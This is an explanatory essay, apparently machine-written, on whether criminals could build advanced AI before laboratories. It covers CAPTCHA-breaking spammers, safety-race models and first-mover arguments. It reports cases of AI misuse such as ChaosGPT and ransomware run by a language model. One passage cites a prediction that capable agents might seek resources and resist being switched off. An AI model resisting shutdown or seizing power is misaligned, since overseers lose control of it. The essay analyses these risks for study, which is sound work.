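# Criminals as developers of advanced AI: whether spammers and organised crime could get there first, and what could stop them

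## The worry and the argument behind it

Most writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence assumes that a company, a university or a government will build the most powerful systems. Since the early 2000s, however, a handful of writers have wondered whether spammers or organised criminals might develop advanced AI before the laboratories do, because criminals can profit from software that passes as a person. The idea began as a half-serious prediction. It has become a more practical concern because criminals now use AI in their work, though mostly systems that others built.

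Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, asked in a blog post, *Spammer AI*, "What if spammers come up with an artificial intelligence before Google does?" The post is undated but almost certainly from 2008. Kelly was reacting to a Washington Post report that spammers might control computers able to read the distorted letters that websites show to new users. Slashdot's *Gmail CAPTCHA Cracked* (2008) reported such an attack on Google's e-mail service in late February. Gulf News' *Computers now able to cheat CAPTCHAs*, a newspaper account that closely matches the one Kelly described, covers the same attack and a newer one on Hotmail.

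### Tests that tell people from programs

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence. A human judge sends typed questions to a person and a computer, each claiming to be the person, and has to work out which is which. In a reverse Turing test, the judge is a computer. It sets a task and decides from the answer whether the respondent is human.

Websites commonly use CAPTCHAs to tell people from programs, usually by asking visitors to read warped letters or pick out images. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) defines a CAPTCHA as any test that a program can generate and grade, that most people can pass and that current programs cannot. The paper avoids the phrase "reverse Turing test" because it can also mean a version of Turing's game in which both players pretend to be the computer. Other writers,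 including the technology journalist Simson Garfinkel, have used the phrase for CAPTCHAs, and the argument about spammers depends on this meaning, in which a computer is the judge.

Spammers had a commercial reason to get past these tests. Free e-mail services gave an account to anyone who asked. Before the tests were introduced, programs signed up for thousands of accounts a minute, according to von Ahn and colleagues. Mail from a large free service is also less likely to end up in a spam filter. A manager at Websense, the security firm that reported the 2008 attacks, told Gulf News that such accounts were "like gold to the malicious attackers". *Evading CAPTCHA* (Overton, 2008) describes the same traffic in bogus accounts at Google, Yahoo and Microsoft.

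In the Gmail case, Websense's staff could not say whether software or low-paid workers were solving the puzzles. They had found a web page in Russian that offered small sums for the work, but the attack's speed and high error rate pointed to software. The Hotmail case looked clearer. An infected decoy computer passed each puzzle to a second computer, which answered in about six seconds, and the analysts took that pace as a sign of software.

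Kelly argued that if computer scientists could not tell whether bots or hired humans were solving Gmail's puzzles, then the bots had met the definition of passing the Turing test. That is a stretch, because Turing's judge holds a conversation and may ask about anything, whereas the Websense analysts had only a log of puzzles and answers that could have come from a person or a program. The post moves in a few lines from the single skill of reading distorted letters to "an artificial intelligence", and much of the later discussion makes the same jump.

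### Stross and the arms race

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross proposed a mechanism on 22 December 2010 in an essay, "It's made out of meat". The linguist Mark Liberman quoted it at length the next day in Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity*. The essay starts from the singularity, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's idea that a machine as clever as a person could soon lead to machines far cleverer. Stross says that such a machine, if one is possible at all, would first appear in spam.

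Spammers write software that wraps an advertisement in a message made to look personal and genuine, and filter makers write software that separates genuine messages from automated ones. Spammers are therefore trying to pass a Turing test that the filter makers administer, and "each faction has a strong incentive to beat the other". Better filters push spammers to imitate people more closely, which pushes filter makers to improve the filters again. Stross compares this to the evolution of predators and prey, and concludes that if machines can handle language at all, the race leads to a "Spamularity", in which discourse is full of advertising that passes as human.

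The argument is conditional, and Stross did not firmly believe the condition. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross complained of readers who took the novel *Accelerando* for a statement of faith, and summarised Stross's own view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist". The spammers also need not win the race. The people building the filters, who work for companies like Google, could win it instead. So Stross could be right about where machine intelligence will appear, and the answer to Kelly's question could still be no. Liberman objected that the spam actually arriving showed no sign of improving.

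Stross was not the first to think of it. In February 2004, a blogger who had just read the article by von Ahn and colleagues predicted in *Spam Will Lead To Artificial Intelligence* that spammers and their opponents would "co-evolve machine intelligence". The post ends with a robot assassin sent back in time to kill Thomas Bayes, whose theorem underlies many spam filters. In November 2010, a month before Stross's essay, Gordon's Notes (2010) already credited "Charles Stross and others" with the speculation. Much later, Stross returned to the word "spamularity" in a post that begins *THOUGHT FOR THE DAY*, declaring that the singularity was cancelled and the spamularity had arrived instead, in the form of "wall to wall spam generators". By then he was complaining about a flood of machine-written text, and the idea no longer depended on spammers inventing anything.

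### How developers make and change a model

None of these writers had to explain what "coming up with" an AI involves. Explaining it today requires a few terms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written for some thirty governments, gives the plainest account of them.

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple connected units. In training, developers feed it up to trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. These strengths, called weights, are what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. The first and longest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given date) from scratch costs hundreds of millions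 of dollars.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Other developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send questions to the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Distillation means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one by using the stronger model's outputs. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and software that lets it plan and carry out a task over many steps. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A filter on the developer's computers has no effect on a copy of the weights running elsewhere.

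### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the worry is a chain of four claims.

1. **Motive.** Criminals stand to gain enough from AI that some of them would do AI research themselves.
2. **Means.** They have the money, skills and computers for it, or could get them, or could get hold of a finished model some other way.
3. **Worse outcome.** A powerful system would do more harm in their hands than in the hands of whoever would otherwise have built it.
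4. **Limits.** Other people can restrict access to the research, the models or the computers, and so make that outcome less likely.

A spammer who profits from passing CAPTCHAs has a motive to pass them, but research is only one way to do it. Evidence that crime groups employ researchers or use unpublished techniques would support the claim about motive, while each case of criminals buying a cheaper substitute weakens it. An early case was already on record when Kelly wrote. In *Excuse Me, Are You Human?*, Garfinkel (2003) estimated that people hired at 40 cents an hour could open e-mail accounts for about two cents each.

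The obvious way to judge whether criminals have the means to develop advanced AI is to compare its cost with their incomes, but they would need more than money. A group would also have to gather scarce engineers and a great many chips, and keep the chips running for months without attracting the police. The discovery of such a project, or of stolen frontier weights in criminal hands, would be strong evidence that criminals have the means. Rising training costs make this less plausible, though cheap ways of copying a finished model make it more so.

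People tend to forget that the third claim is a comparison. A crime committed with AI supports it only if the same criminals would have done less harm with a model rented from a company, or if the company or government that would otherwise have come first would have behaved better. Some writers add that the first builder of a far superior system could stop everyone else from catching up, which would make that builder's character matter a great deal.

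The useful evidence on whether limits work is what happened after someone imposed one. The claim that they work holds to the extent that criminals then paid more, waited longer or gave up, but it fails if an equivalent tool was on sale elsewhere within weeks. This last step of the argument can fail even if the other three hold. That would be the worst case, because the worry would be sound and there would be no remedy.

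### Building, altering and using

How strong each step looks depends heavily on whether the criminals build a model from scratch, alter an existing one, or simply use one. Malicious developers build or substantially alter a system in order to commit crime, while malicious users commit crime with somebody else's system. Kelly and Stross were writing about malicious developers, but nearly all news coverage concerns malicious users.

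Criminals have built software of their own, at least of a narrow kind. Leyden (2008) reported in *Spam swine break next-gen CAPTCHAs* that the makers of XRumer, a program for spamming web forums with advertisements, claimed it could defeat the improved CAPTCHAs at both Hotmail and Google. If the claim was true, they had solved a real pattern-recognition problem, at least well enough to sell the program, but such a program is far simpler than a frontier model.

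Altering an existing model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. As a lawful example, Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its model V3 on the outputs of another of its models, R1, for about $10,000. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what a leading system costs to train from scratch. The figure excludes the original training of V3, but altering a model is attractive precisely because somebody else has already paid for that stage. Some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples taken from a leading model. A fraud group with a downloaded open-weight model and some competent staff could attempt something similar.

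Using an existing model requires the least. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, includes a case from Hangzhou, China, where police described a gang that got past a large website's login check without training a model of its own. It put stolen photographs into a model on a foreign platform and used the resulting faces. A more striking case is JadePuffer, from July 2026, which *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) calls the first documented ransomware operation (extortion by locking up a victim's data) carried out entirely by a language model. The same paper draws on abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds that attackers mostly use language models to speed up work they already do, and rarely for new kinds of attack.

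Writers do not always keep the three apart. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses the category "maliciously aligned agents" for agents that people have given criminal aims during design, training or deployment. This grouping makes sense for a lawyer, since a human is plainly to blame in each case, but it does not separate groups able to train a model from those that merely gave a rented agent a bad instruction. That difference matters when asking who could build what. The paper does note that the cost of training frontier models had until recently confined the danger to actors with a lot of capital, though this is much less true of instructing a rented agent than of training a model.

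### First in the world, or soon after

Kelly asked about spammers developing advanced AI before Google. *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* also concerns malicious people getting there first. It considers what people who want to cause suffering for its own sake, of the kind who become mass shooters, might do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all mental work. To cause a catastrophe, the essay says, they would have to learn how to create AGI and also be the first to use it to destroy or take over the world.

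Another version of the worry doesn't depend on criminals getting there first. In *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), AI Impacts considers a future where many people can build AGI, and judges that disaster is much more likely if more than a small number of well-resourced actors can do it. In that future, a criminal group may still matter even if it is the tenth to build AGI, or does so two years after the first.

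The claim that criminals could develop advanced AI first needs different evidence from the claim that they could do so soon after others. It is possible to think the first absurd and the second likely. To be first, criminals would have to outdo the world's best-funded laboratories, and they couldn't do that by copying, because distillation requires a stronger model to copy. They could follow soon after just by waiting for costs to fall and capable weights to become available. Bengio and colleagues think this is already happening to a degree, because distillation and methods for spreading training over many separate computers increasingly let actors with fewer resources develop powerful systems.

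### Which criminals

"Criminals" covers people with very little in common. The World Economic Forum's article on the deliberate creation of harmful AI, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016), lists militaries, governments, corporations, hackers, doomsday cults and psychopaths. It lists criminals separately, as people who might want AI systems to act for them to avoid risk and responsibility. This motive differs from the spammer's and is arguably a stronger reason to want an agent.

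Spammers in the strict sense are advertisers. They earn very little per message and depend on volume, so they won't spend much to make any one message clever. Online fraud groups make their money from individual victims, through stolen card details, false identities or extortion, so a convincing imitation of a person is worth far more to them. The line between the two trades shifted while Kelly and Stross were writing. The media scholar Finn Brunton says in Scientific American's *Spam* that better filters left little money in plain advertising, and spam turned towards fraud and malicious software, where one successful message could bring in thousands of dollars instead of the earlier five or ten. Other spammers looked for ways to send even more messages for even less money.

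Traditional organised crime groups, such as mafias and drug cartels, have income from outside computing. They are the criminals most likely to be able to pay for a large training run, but they have less obvious use for one, and money doesn't guarantee that engineers will work for them. Members of abusive communities make or share material such as non-consensual sexual images, often without seeking profit, so an argument based on the economics of crime barely applies to them. With their small budgets, they could do little more than alter or use an existing model.

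States have the money, staff and legal power to run a project in the open, so a state building a frontier model is no evidence that a gang could. But reports of misuse often mix states and gangs. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* discusses both presumed state operators who run covert propaganda and hacking groups that develop malicious software and obtain jobs by deception. Some of those hacking groups work for governments but also steal like criminals.

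## Why it would matter who built it

Safety researchers give four reasons to expect more harm from a powerful AI system if a crime group built it, either before anyone else or soon after, than if someone else had a similar system. Each reason starts from a premise about the builder and draws a conclusion about the system.

1. A malicious developer wants something harmful. A system that does exactly what this developer wants will therefore do harm.
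2. Safety work costs time and money, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Criminals already live at other people's expense and have little reason to pay for it, so their system is more likely to go wrong.
3. A criminal project has to hide. No regulator, outside expert or worried customer will therefore find its mistakes.
4. Criminals gain from software that acts alone, because any link between them and the software is potential evidence. They may therefore release a system that nobody, themselves included, can call back.

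The four fit together less well than they seem to, though each sounds plausible. A developer who skips safety work may never learn how to make a system obey, which they would need to know for it to carry out harmful orders reliably.

### Harm on purpose

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted the ways an AI system could become dangerous by timing and cause. The system can become dangerous before or after its release, and the cause can be someone's deliberate intent, a mistake, the system's surroundings or its own changes to itself. This gives eight pathways. Some are unlikely, such as a cosmic ray flipping the one bit on which a system's good behaviour depends. A malicious developer falls under deliberate intent before release, and a malicious user under deliberate intent after release.

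Most safety research deals with mistakes in design. Yampolskiy thinks deliberate malice matters more, because someone building a harmful system on purpose can include every fault that a careless person might include by accident. When a designer intends the danger, sceptics can't reply, as they often do to warnings about AI, that it is a side effect of particular designs and may never appear.

Yampolskiy concludes more than his argument supports. It shows that the worst deliberate system would be at least as bad as the worst accidental one, but not how likely anyone is to build it. That depends on whether someone wants such a system and has the skill to make it.

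*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven possible makers of dangerous AI, and the World Economic Forum's article brought that list to a wider public. The groups' aims vary widely. Some depressed people might want an AI to kill them. Two groups don't want a catastrophe: people who deny the risk and ignore caution to prove their point, and unscrupulous safety researchers who create a problem to keep their funding. Criminals are on the list because, as the article said, they might want a proxy to take the risk for them.

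Yampolskiy's earlier paper had already described such a proxy, a program that commits crimes while shielding its creator from the law. It cites a January 2015 news story about a program that bought drugs and a fake passport online, and predicts that smarter software could commit insider trading, tax fraud and eventually almost any crime. This would be bad, but criminals pursuing their own goals would only cause more ordinary crime. A catastrophe would have to come from the power of the first system or from accidents.

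### What coming first might decide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the fullest early account of why the first builder might matter so much. He published it as a chapter (Yudkowsky, 2008) of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He calls an AI "Friendly" if its actions are good for humanity on the whole. He also describes a first-mover effect, in which the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the character of the first mind to pass some key threshold of intelligence.

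The effect assumes that the first AI past the threshold could wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and could stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm if it is Friendly. The threshold might be the ability to build things in the physical world very fast, control of a unique resource such as the computing power of the whole internet, or the point at which each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to at least one more. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, the chain dies out after about 1,700 improvements on average. At 1.0006, the expected number has no limit. Yudkowsky's chapter takes the figure of 1.0006 from the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, where it was enough to double the neutrons every two minutes.

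Under both assumptions, a criminal group would decide the outcome if it built the first AI, but would hardly matter if it came second, because the first AI would already be in its way. Yudkowsky also considers worlds without a first-mover effect. In one, no early AI can do catastrophic damage alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. A crime group's AI would then be harmful, but everyone else could contain it, much as they can contain a crime group. In another, a single AI can destroy humanity whatever the others do, and no AI can stop people from building more. It would then make no difference when criminals built theirs. Yudkowsky compares this case to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up, and is glad to find it unlikely.

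Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in intelligence were the most likely course of events but admitted he had no precise calculation to support this. The evidence since then is mixed at best. Bengio and colleagues describe how distillation and open weights have let followers copy leaders, which looks more like a race among many close competitors than one with a lone winner. But competitors can stay close until one of them reaches the threshold. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the winning AI acquires the decisive technology only six hours before its rival.

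### Can recklessness beat skill?

If coming first decides so much, every developer is tempted to hurry, and safety is an obvious thing to cut. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this temptation. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI either succeeds or causes a disaster, and its probability of success equals the winner's level of safety, whatever precautions the other teams took.

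A laboratory with a capability of 1.2 that insists on complete safety scores 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. A crime group with a capability of 0.5 that takes no precautions scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The group wins with less than half the laboratory's capability, and disaster is certain.

There is a limit to this, because dropping every precaution gains a team one point at most. A less skilled team can win by cutting safety only if the gap in skill is smaller than the lead it gains by doing so. If the laboratory's capability had been 1.6, it would have scored 0.6 and won in complete safety. A spam gang in 2008 was presumably much more than one point behind Google.

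The example also assumes that the laboratory does not respond while a rival overtakes it. Armstrong and colleagues are mainly interested in teams that respond to each other, so they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The most capable team then always wins, but it may have cut its own safety to do so. Suppose everyone knows that the laboratory's capability is 0.8 and the crime group's is 0.5, and each side thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. The laboratory can set its safety level as high as its lead, 0.3, and still score 0.5, which the group cannot beat even if it takes no precautions. The laboratory then has a 0.7 probability of causing a disaster.

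In this model, a criminal rival could therefore do damage without winning, as long as it was close to winning and the others knew that.

For general results, the model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill counts relative to risk-taking. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds that tiny amount to the risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, so s = µ/(en). (If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.) With two teams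 and both µ and e equal to 1, safety is 1/2, and so is the probability of disaster.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster for some other small cases:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
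| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1/2 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

In these cases, adding a third team makes things worse, and so does more enmity. Laboratories would presumably dread a crime group's success more than another laboratory's, so a criminal entrant might increase both the number of teams and the enmity between them. Credible news that a gang was close to success would also be dangerous, because it would give everyone else a reason to cut corners.

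The model assumes that every team would rather avoid a disaster and that all would lose equally from one. A fraudster who hopes to spend the money has as much to lose as a laboratory's director. The model therefore doesn't support the premise that criminals care less about safety, at least where the danger threatens them too. Criminals have less reason to care about harm that falls only on strangers, but the model doesn't include such harm. It also doesn't cover doomsday groups. The paper excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success (an enmity above 1), and a group that wanted a disaster for its own sake would lose nothing by dropping every precaution.

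A reader on the LessWrong discussion page *AI arms race* also objected that a system has to be safe in some respects to work at all. A fraud program that empties its owner's account is useless to them. Some of the safety in the model is therefore part of capability, and even the most callous developer would work on that part.

### Out of sight and out of reach

A criminal project would also lack the checks that catch mistakes in other projects. Pistono and Yampolskiy say that secrecy and a lack of expert oversight make dangerous systems more likely, whether or not their makers mean harm. They suggest that boards of specialists review research proposals and slow down or stop the risky ones, but criminals would be unlikely to submit theirs.

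But lawful companies also keep their software secret, and Pistono and Yampolskiy direct most of their complaint at closed, proprietary software. A regulator can demand to see a company's records, and its employees can resign and say why, while an engineer with doubts about a gang's project has fewer options. Pistono and Yampolskiy do not think openness would settle the matter either, because published code might let people with little skill turn a safe system into a harmful one, and they leave that problem unsolved.

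In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) partly explain why someone would release a system that they could not recall. Their study, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford, covers technology that existed or seemed likely within five years. They expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, to make new kinds of attack possible, and to make attacks in general more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. Automation keeps attackers anonymous and spares them the sight of their victims, so some people may do through software what they would not do in person. In some cases, attackers have no way to send orders to a program after releasing it. Stuxnet, the program that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, worked on computers with no outside connection and had to act without instructions.

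In one of the study's invented scenarios, organised crime gangs in eastern Europe release self-spreading ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people pay €300 each, for a total of billions of euros. The outbreak ends only when software makers send out countermeasures, which disable millions more devices. The gangs invent very little. They adopt techniques for finding software flaws a year or two after large companies and governments have begun using them for defence, so they can cause this harm without being the first to build anything.

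*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a real attempt to release a hostile agent. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, somebody used it to run an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity and attain immortality. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but it was too weak to do more. Whoever started it had not trained a model, so this is an example of a malicious user rather than a malicious developer.

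Hendrycks and colleagues also explain how someone who only wants money could cause much greater harm. Agents get more done with fewer restrictions, so a bad actor is likely to give them ambitious goals and little supervision. Money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any ambitious goal, so a sufficiently capable agent might pursue them without being told to, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. This is a prediction about future systems, and ChaosGPT came nowhere near it, but it is the most plausible way for ordinary criminal greed to lead to an unintended catastrophe.

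### When one is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the more people who can cause a disaster with a dangerous technology, the less it matters that most of them never would. If each of ten groups independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 1 per cent. With a thousand groups, it would be 63 per cent. Even a single well-meaning research team could put everyone at risk by publishing a dangerous model it wrongly believed was safe.

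The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three inventors of the race model, took this thought further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, any science student could eventually have worked out how to make one, and no government could have kept the method secret or removed all the materials.

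The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to solve problems between states. People's motives also vary widely. Many people follow their own interest, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

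Profit-seeking criminals belong to the self-interested majority, but they could still have a motive for mass destruction. When Bostrom imagines who would blow up cities if the bombs were easy to make, he includes extortionists as well as nihilists. Extortion works only if people believe the threat, so a gang might destroy one city to make the others pay.

Bostrom doesn't say that advanced AI is a black ball, and he regards the whole hypothesis as an open question. Real nuclear weapons turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Only nine states have them, and no non-state group is believed to have ever had one. A frontier model is also hard to make, but its weights, unlike plutonium, are a computer file that people can copy. So the nuclear precedent is reassuring about criminals building a model from scratch, but much less so about criminals stealing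 one.

Bostrom thinks that protection against black balls in general would take constant surveillance of everyone and far stronger world government. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming vulnerable in this way and warns of the dangers of relying too heavily on government. The hypothesis is a weak basis for drastic policy until somebody identifies an actual black ball, because believing it mistakenly could itself do great harm.

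### Criminals need victims with money

Thieves need people who own things, and online fraud also needs working banks, telephones and payment systems, so a gang that ruined them would lose its income. Yudkowsky made a general version of this objection in a second chapter of the 2008 book. He argued that even villains "require a world in which to achieve their goals", so if anyone destroys the Earth, it will probably be by mistake.

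The LessWrong post *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, written by mid-2012, quotes that passage and agrees with it, but points out that it rules out little, because an action can do enormous harm without destroying the world. The post's concern is people who would use a powerful AI for themselves and their relatives while believing they were helping everybody, which is what "halfway on purpose" means.

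Competition between gangs also weakens the objection. Criminals as a class may need a healthy economy, but no single gang can preserve one by holding back, because another gang may take whatever it leaves. For the same reason, fishermen have overfished seas they all depended on. Self-interest therefore protects well against deliberate catastrophe but poorly against heavy losses, and it protects against accidents only if the criminals foresee them.

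None of this restrains a doomsday group. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to end the world, and a group with that aim has no use for a functioning banking system. But doomsday groups are rare. Hendrycks and colleagues note that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 per cent of the population, but this is a poor guide to how many people want mass death, since almost none of them ever try to cause it.

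### Careful builders can fail too

Good intentions may not be enough to keep control of a very capable system. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a story, possibly untrue, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did perfectly on their photographs but no better than chance on the army's, because all their tank pictures came from cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, accept that advanced AI could give overwhelming power to the group that controls it, but they concentrate on systems that do harm even though their owners mean well. A powerful AI could do such harm if it were merely indifferent to whether people survive.

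Who builds the system matters much less if careful builders are also likely to fail. If a criminal's system had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful laboratory's had a 10% chance, the choice of builder would change the risk by 80 percentage points. If the laboratory's chance were 80%, the difference would be only 10 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic. In 2008 Yudkowsky advised making sure that the first AI was Friendly. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that makes no exception for well-meaning builders.

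*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an AI as aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AI that is more capable than people might take power for itself, while an aligned one would obey its owners, who might be malicious. Large-scale deliberate misuse therefore requires an AI that its owner can control. Anyone who has skipped the work of alignment can't use such a system to run a dictatorship or a fraud business.

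As long as nobody knows how to control a very capable system, a criminal's malice adds little to the danger, though a criminal's haste to skip safety work may add a lot. Once reliable control methods exist and criminals can copy them, malice matters a great deal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think techniques that avoid this are possible in principle. If they are right, knowing who holds the system becomes more important as alignment improves.

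Being unable to control an AI is an obstacle for profit-seekers, because an AI that ignores its owner earns the owner nothing. It is much less of an obstacle for a group that wants destruction and doesn't care whether the AI follows orders in causing it.

### States, and ordinary fraud

Governments have more money than gangs, and they can work in the open, draft experts and make their own projects legal. The 2012 LessWrong post predicted that any first mover would have the backing of a rich organisation, and named IBM, Google and the United States Department of Defense. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about small groups and, separately, about governments that might use AI to watch everybody, suppress dissent and stay in power indefinitely. They think AI could help a regime survive its dictator's death, which has often been a moment of weakness.

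On this view criminals are a minor concern. A gang that wanted money might even do less lasting damage with a powerful AI than a government that wanted permanent control, which seriously weakens the claim that the outcome would be worse in criminal hands. The argument doesn't apply to a doomsday group, because almost any government would be preferable to one. The remedies also conflict. Keeping powerful systems in a few trusted hands protects people from gangs and cults, but it concentrates the power that Hendrycks and colleagues fear a government would abuse.

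A more practical complaint is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from ordinary fraud, which hurts people now. The two can be discussed together, as Brundage and colleagues do in a study that covers weapons and propaganda as well as targeted phishing, where a fraudster researches a victim and writes as a friend or colleague. Such messages work better than mass mailings but take skilled labour, so criminals have had to choose between quality and quantity. AI makes that choice less necessary. But police forces and regulators have limited staff, and the two dangers call for different work. Guarding the weights of the best models does little to prevent fraud that a much weaker model could help carry out. The complaint is strongest when the criminals want money, because fraud is the harm they are most likely to do. It hardly applies to doomsday groups, whose plans a fraud squad would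 be unlikely to discover.

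## Whether reverse Turing tests drive criminals to do AI research

The idea that spammers might advance AI is older than Kelly's post and came from the inventors of the CAPTCHA, who saw it as an advantage. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, proposed that websites base their tests on unsolved AI problems. A website could then tell people from programs until somebody wrote a program that passed the test, which would be an advance in AI. They hoped such tests would lead security researchers, "as well as otherwise malicious programmers, to advance the field of AI".

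Reverse Turing tests led people to do AI research, but most of the known researchers worked at universities and companies. Spammers wrote some solving software of their own, and also found that hiring people to solve the tests was very cheap.

### Basing a test on an unsolved problem

The proposal borrows a method from cryptography. Cryptographers usually can't prove that a cipher is unbreakable, so they show that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody has yet solved, such as factoring a very large number. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced the mathematical problem with an AI problem. They accepted that if people can pass a test, nobody can prove that no program could, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it.

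Their definition of a CAPTCHA has several parts:

- An AI problem is a triple, P = (S, D, f). S is a set of questions, D is the probability of each question coming up, and f gives the right answers. At least some people must be able to answer well.
- A program is a (δ, τ) solution to P if it never takes longer than time τ and answers correctly with probability at least δ. P is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is such a solution and AI researchers agree that one is hard to find.
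- A test V is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
- V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and there exist a (δ, τ)-hard problem P and a program A with the following property: if any program B passes V with probability greater than η, then A, using B as a component, is a (δ, τ) solution to P.

For example, at least 90% of people would pass a (0.9, 0.8, 0.05)-CAPTCHA more than 80% of the time. Anyone whose program passed it more than 5% of the time could use that program to solve a problem nobody had solved.

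Yahoo's registration page used a reverse Turing test. A program picked a word, made an image of it, distorted the image at random and asked the user to type the word. An attacker may know the dictionary, the fonts, the possible distortions and the source code, but not the random choices. Von Ahn and colleagues ruled out tests that rely on a secret, such as a private collection of paragraphs, because an attacker who got hold of the secret would beat the test without improving AI.

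The gap between people and programs on each puzzle need not be large, because a website can set several puzzles in a row. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program solves it 10% of the time. If the website sets three puzzles and admits anyone who solves at least two, people will get in about 97% of the time and the program less than 3%.

Under the "no current program" definition, a test stops being a CAPTCHA once someone has a program that solves the underlying problem, and the website then needs a new test. Von Ahn and colleagues knew that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They thought this mattered less for CAPTCHAs than for encryption, because an encrypted file may have to stay secret for years, while a visitor has to answer a CAPTCHA within a short time.

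### What the definition assumes about the attacker

In the definition, B is a program, so von Ahn and colleagues showed only that breaking a good CAPTCHA by machine takes progress in AI. Spammers can instead send the puzzle to a person, who has a good chance of passing because the test has to be one that most people can pass. The spammers then get through without solving any AI problem.

They called a CAPTCHA "a cryptographic protocol". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) instead describes the premise as economic, in that the task should be cheap for a person and expensive for software. That is closer to how spammers would see it, since a spammer wants accounts and will choose the cheapest way to get them.

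Even an attack by machine may advance AI less than the theory suggests. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Looking To Spammers To Solve Hard AI Problems* (2009) pointed out that a spammer can manage with a success rate of 5 to 10%, since the program can try again. Software for digitising books is nearly useless unless it gets well over 90% right. A website can allow for this by choosing a test with a very low η, but then a successful attacker may have only slightly improved a program that still reads distorted text badly.

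Another reader objected that spammers wouldn't publish their methods, because websites would respond and rival spammers would steal them. If spammers kept their discoveries secret, the rest of the field wouldn't benefit as von Ahn and colleagues hoped. Secrecy would also increase the risk of criminals getting ahead.

### The half-million-dollar bounties

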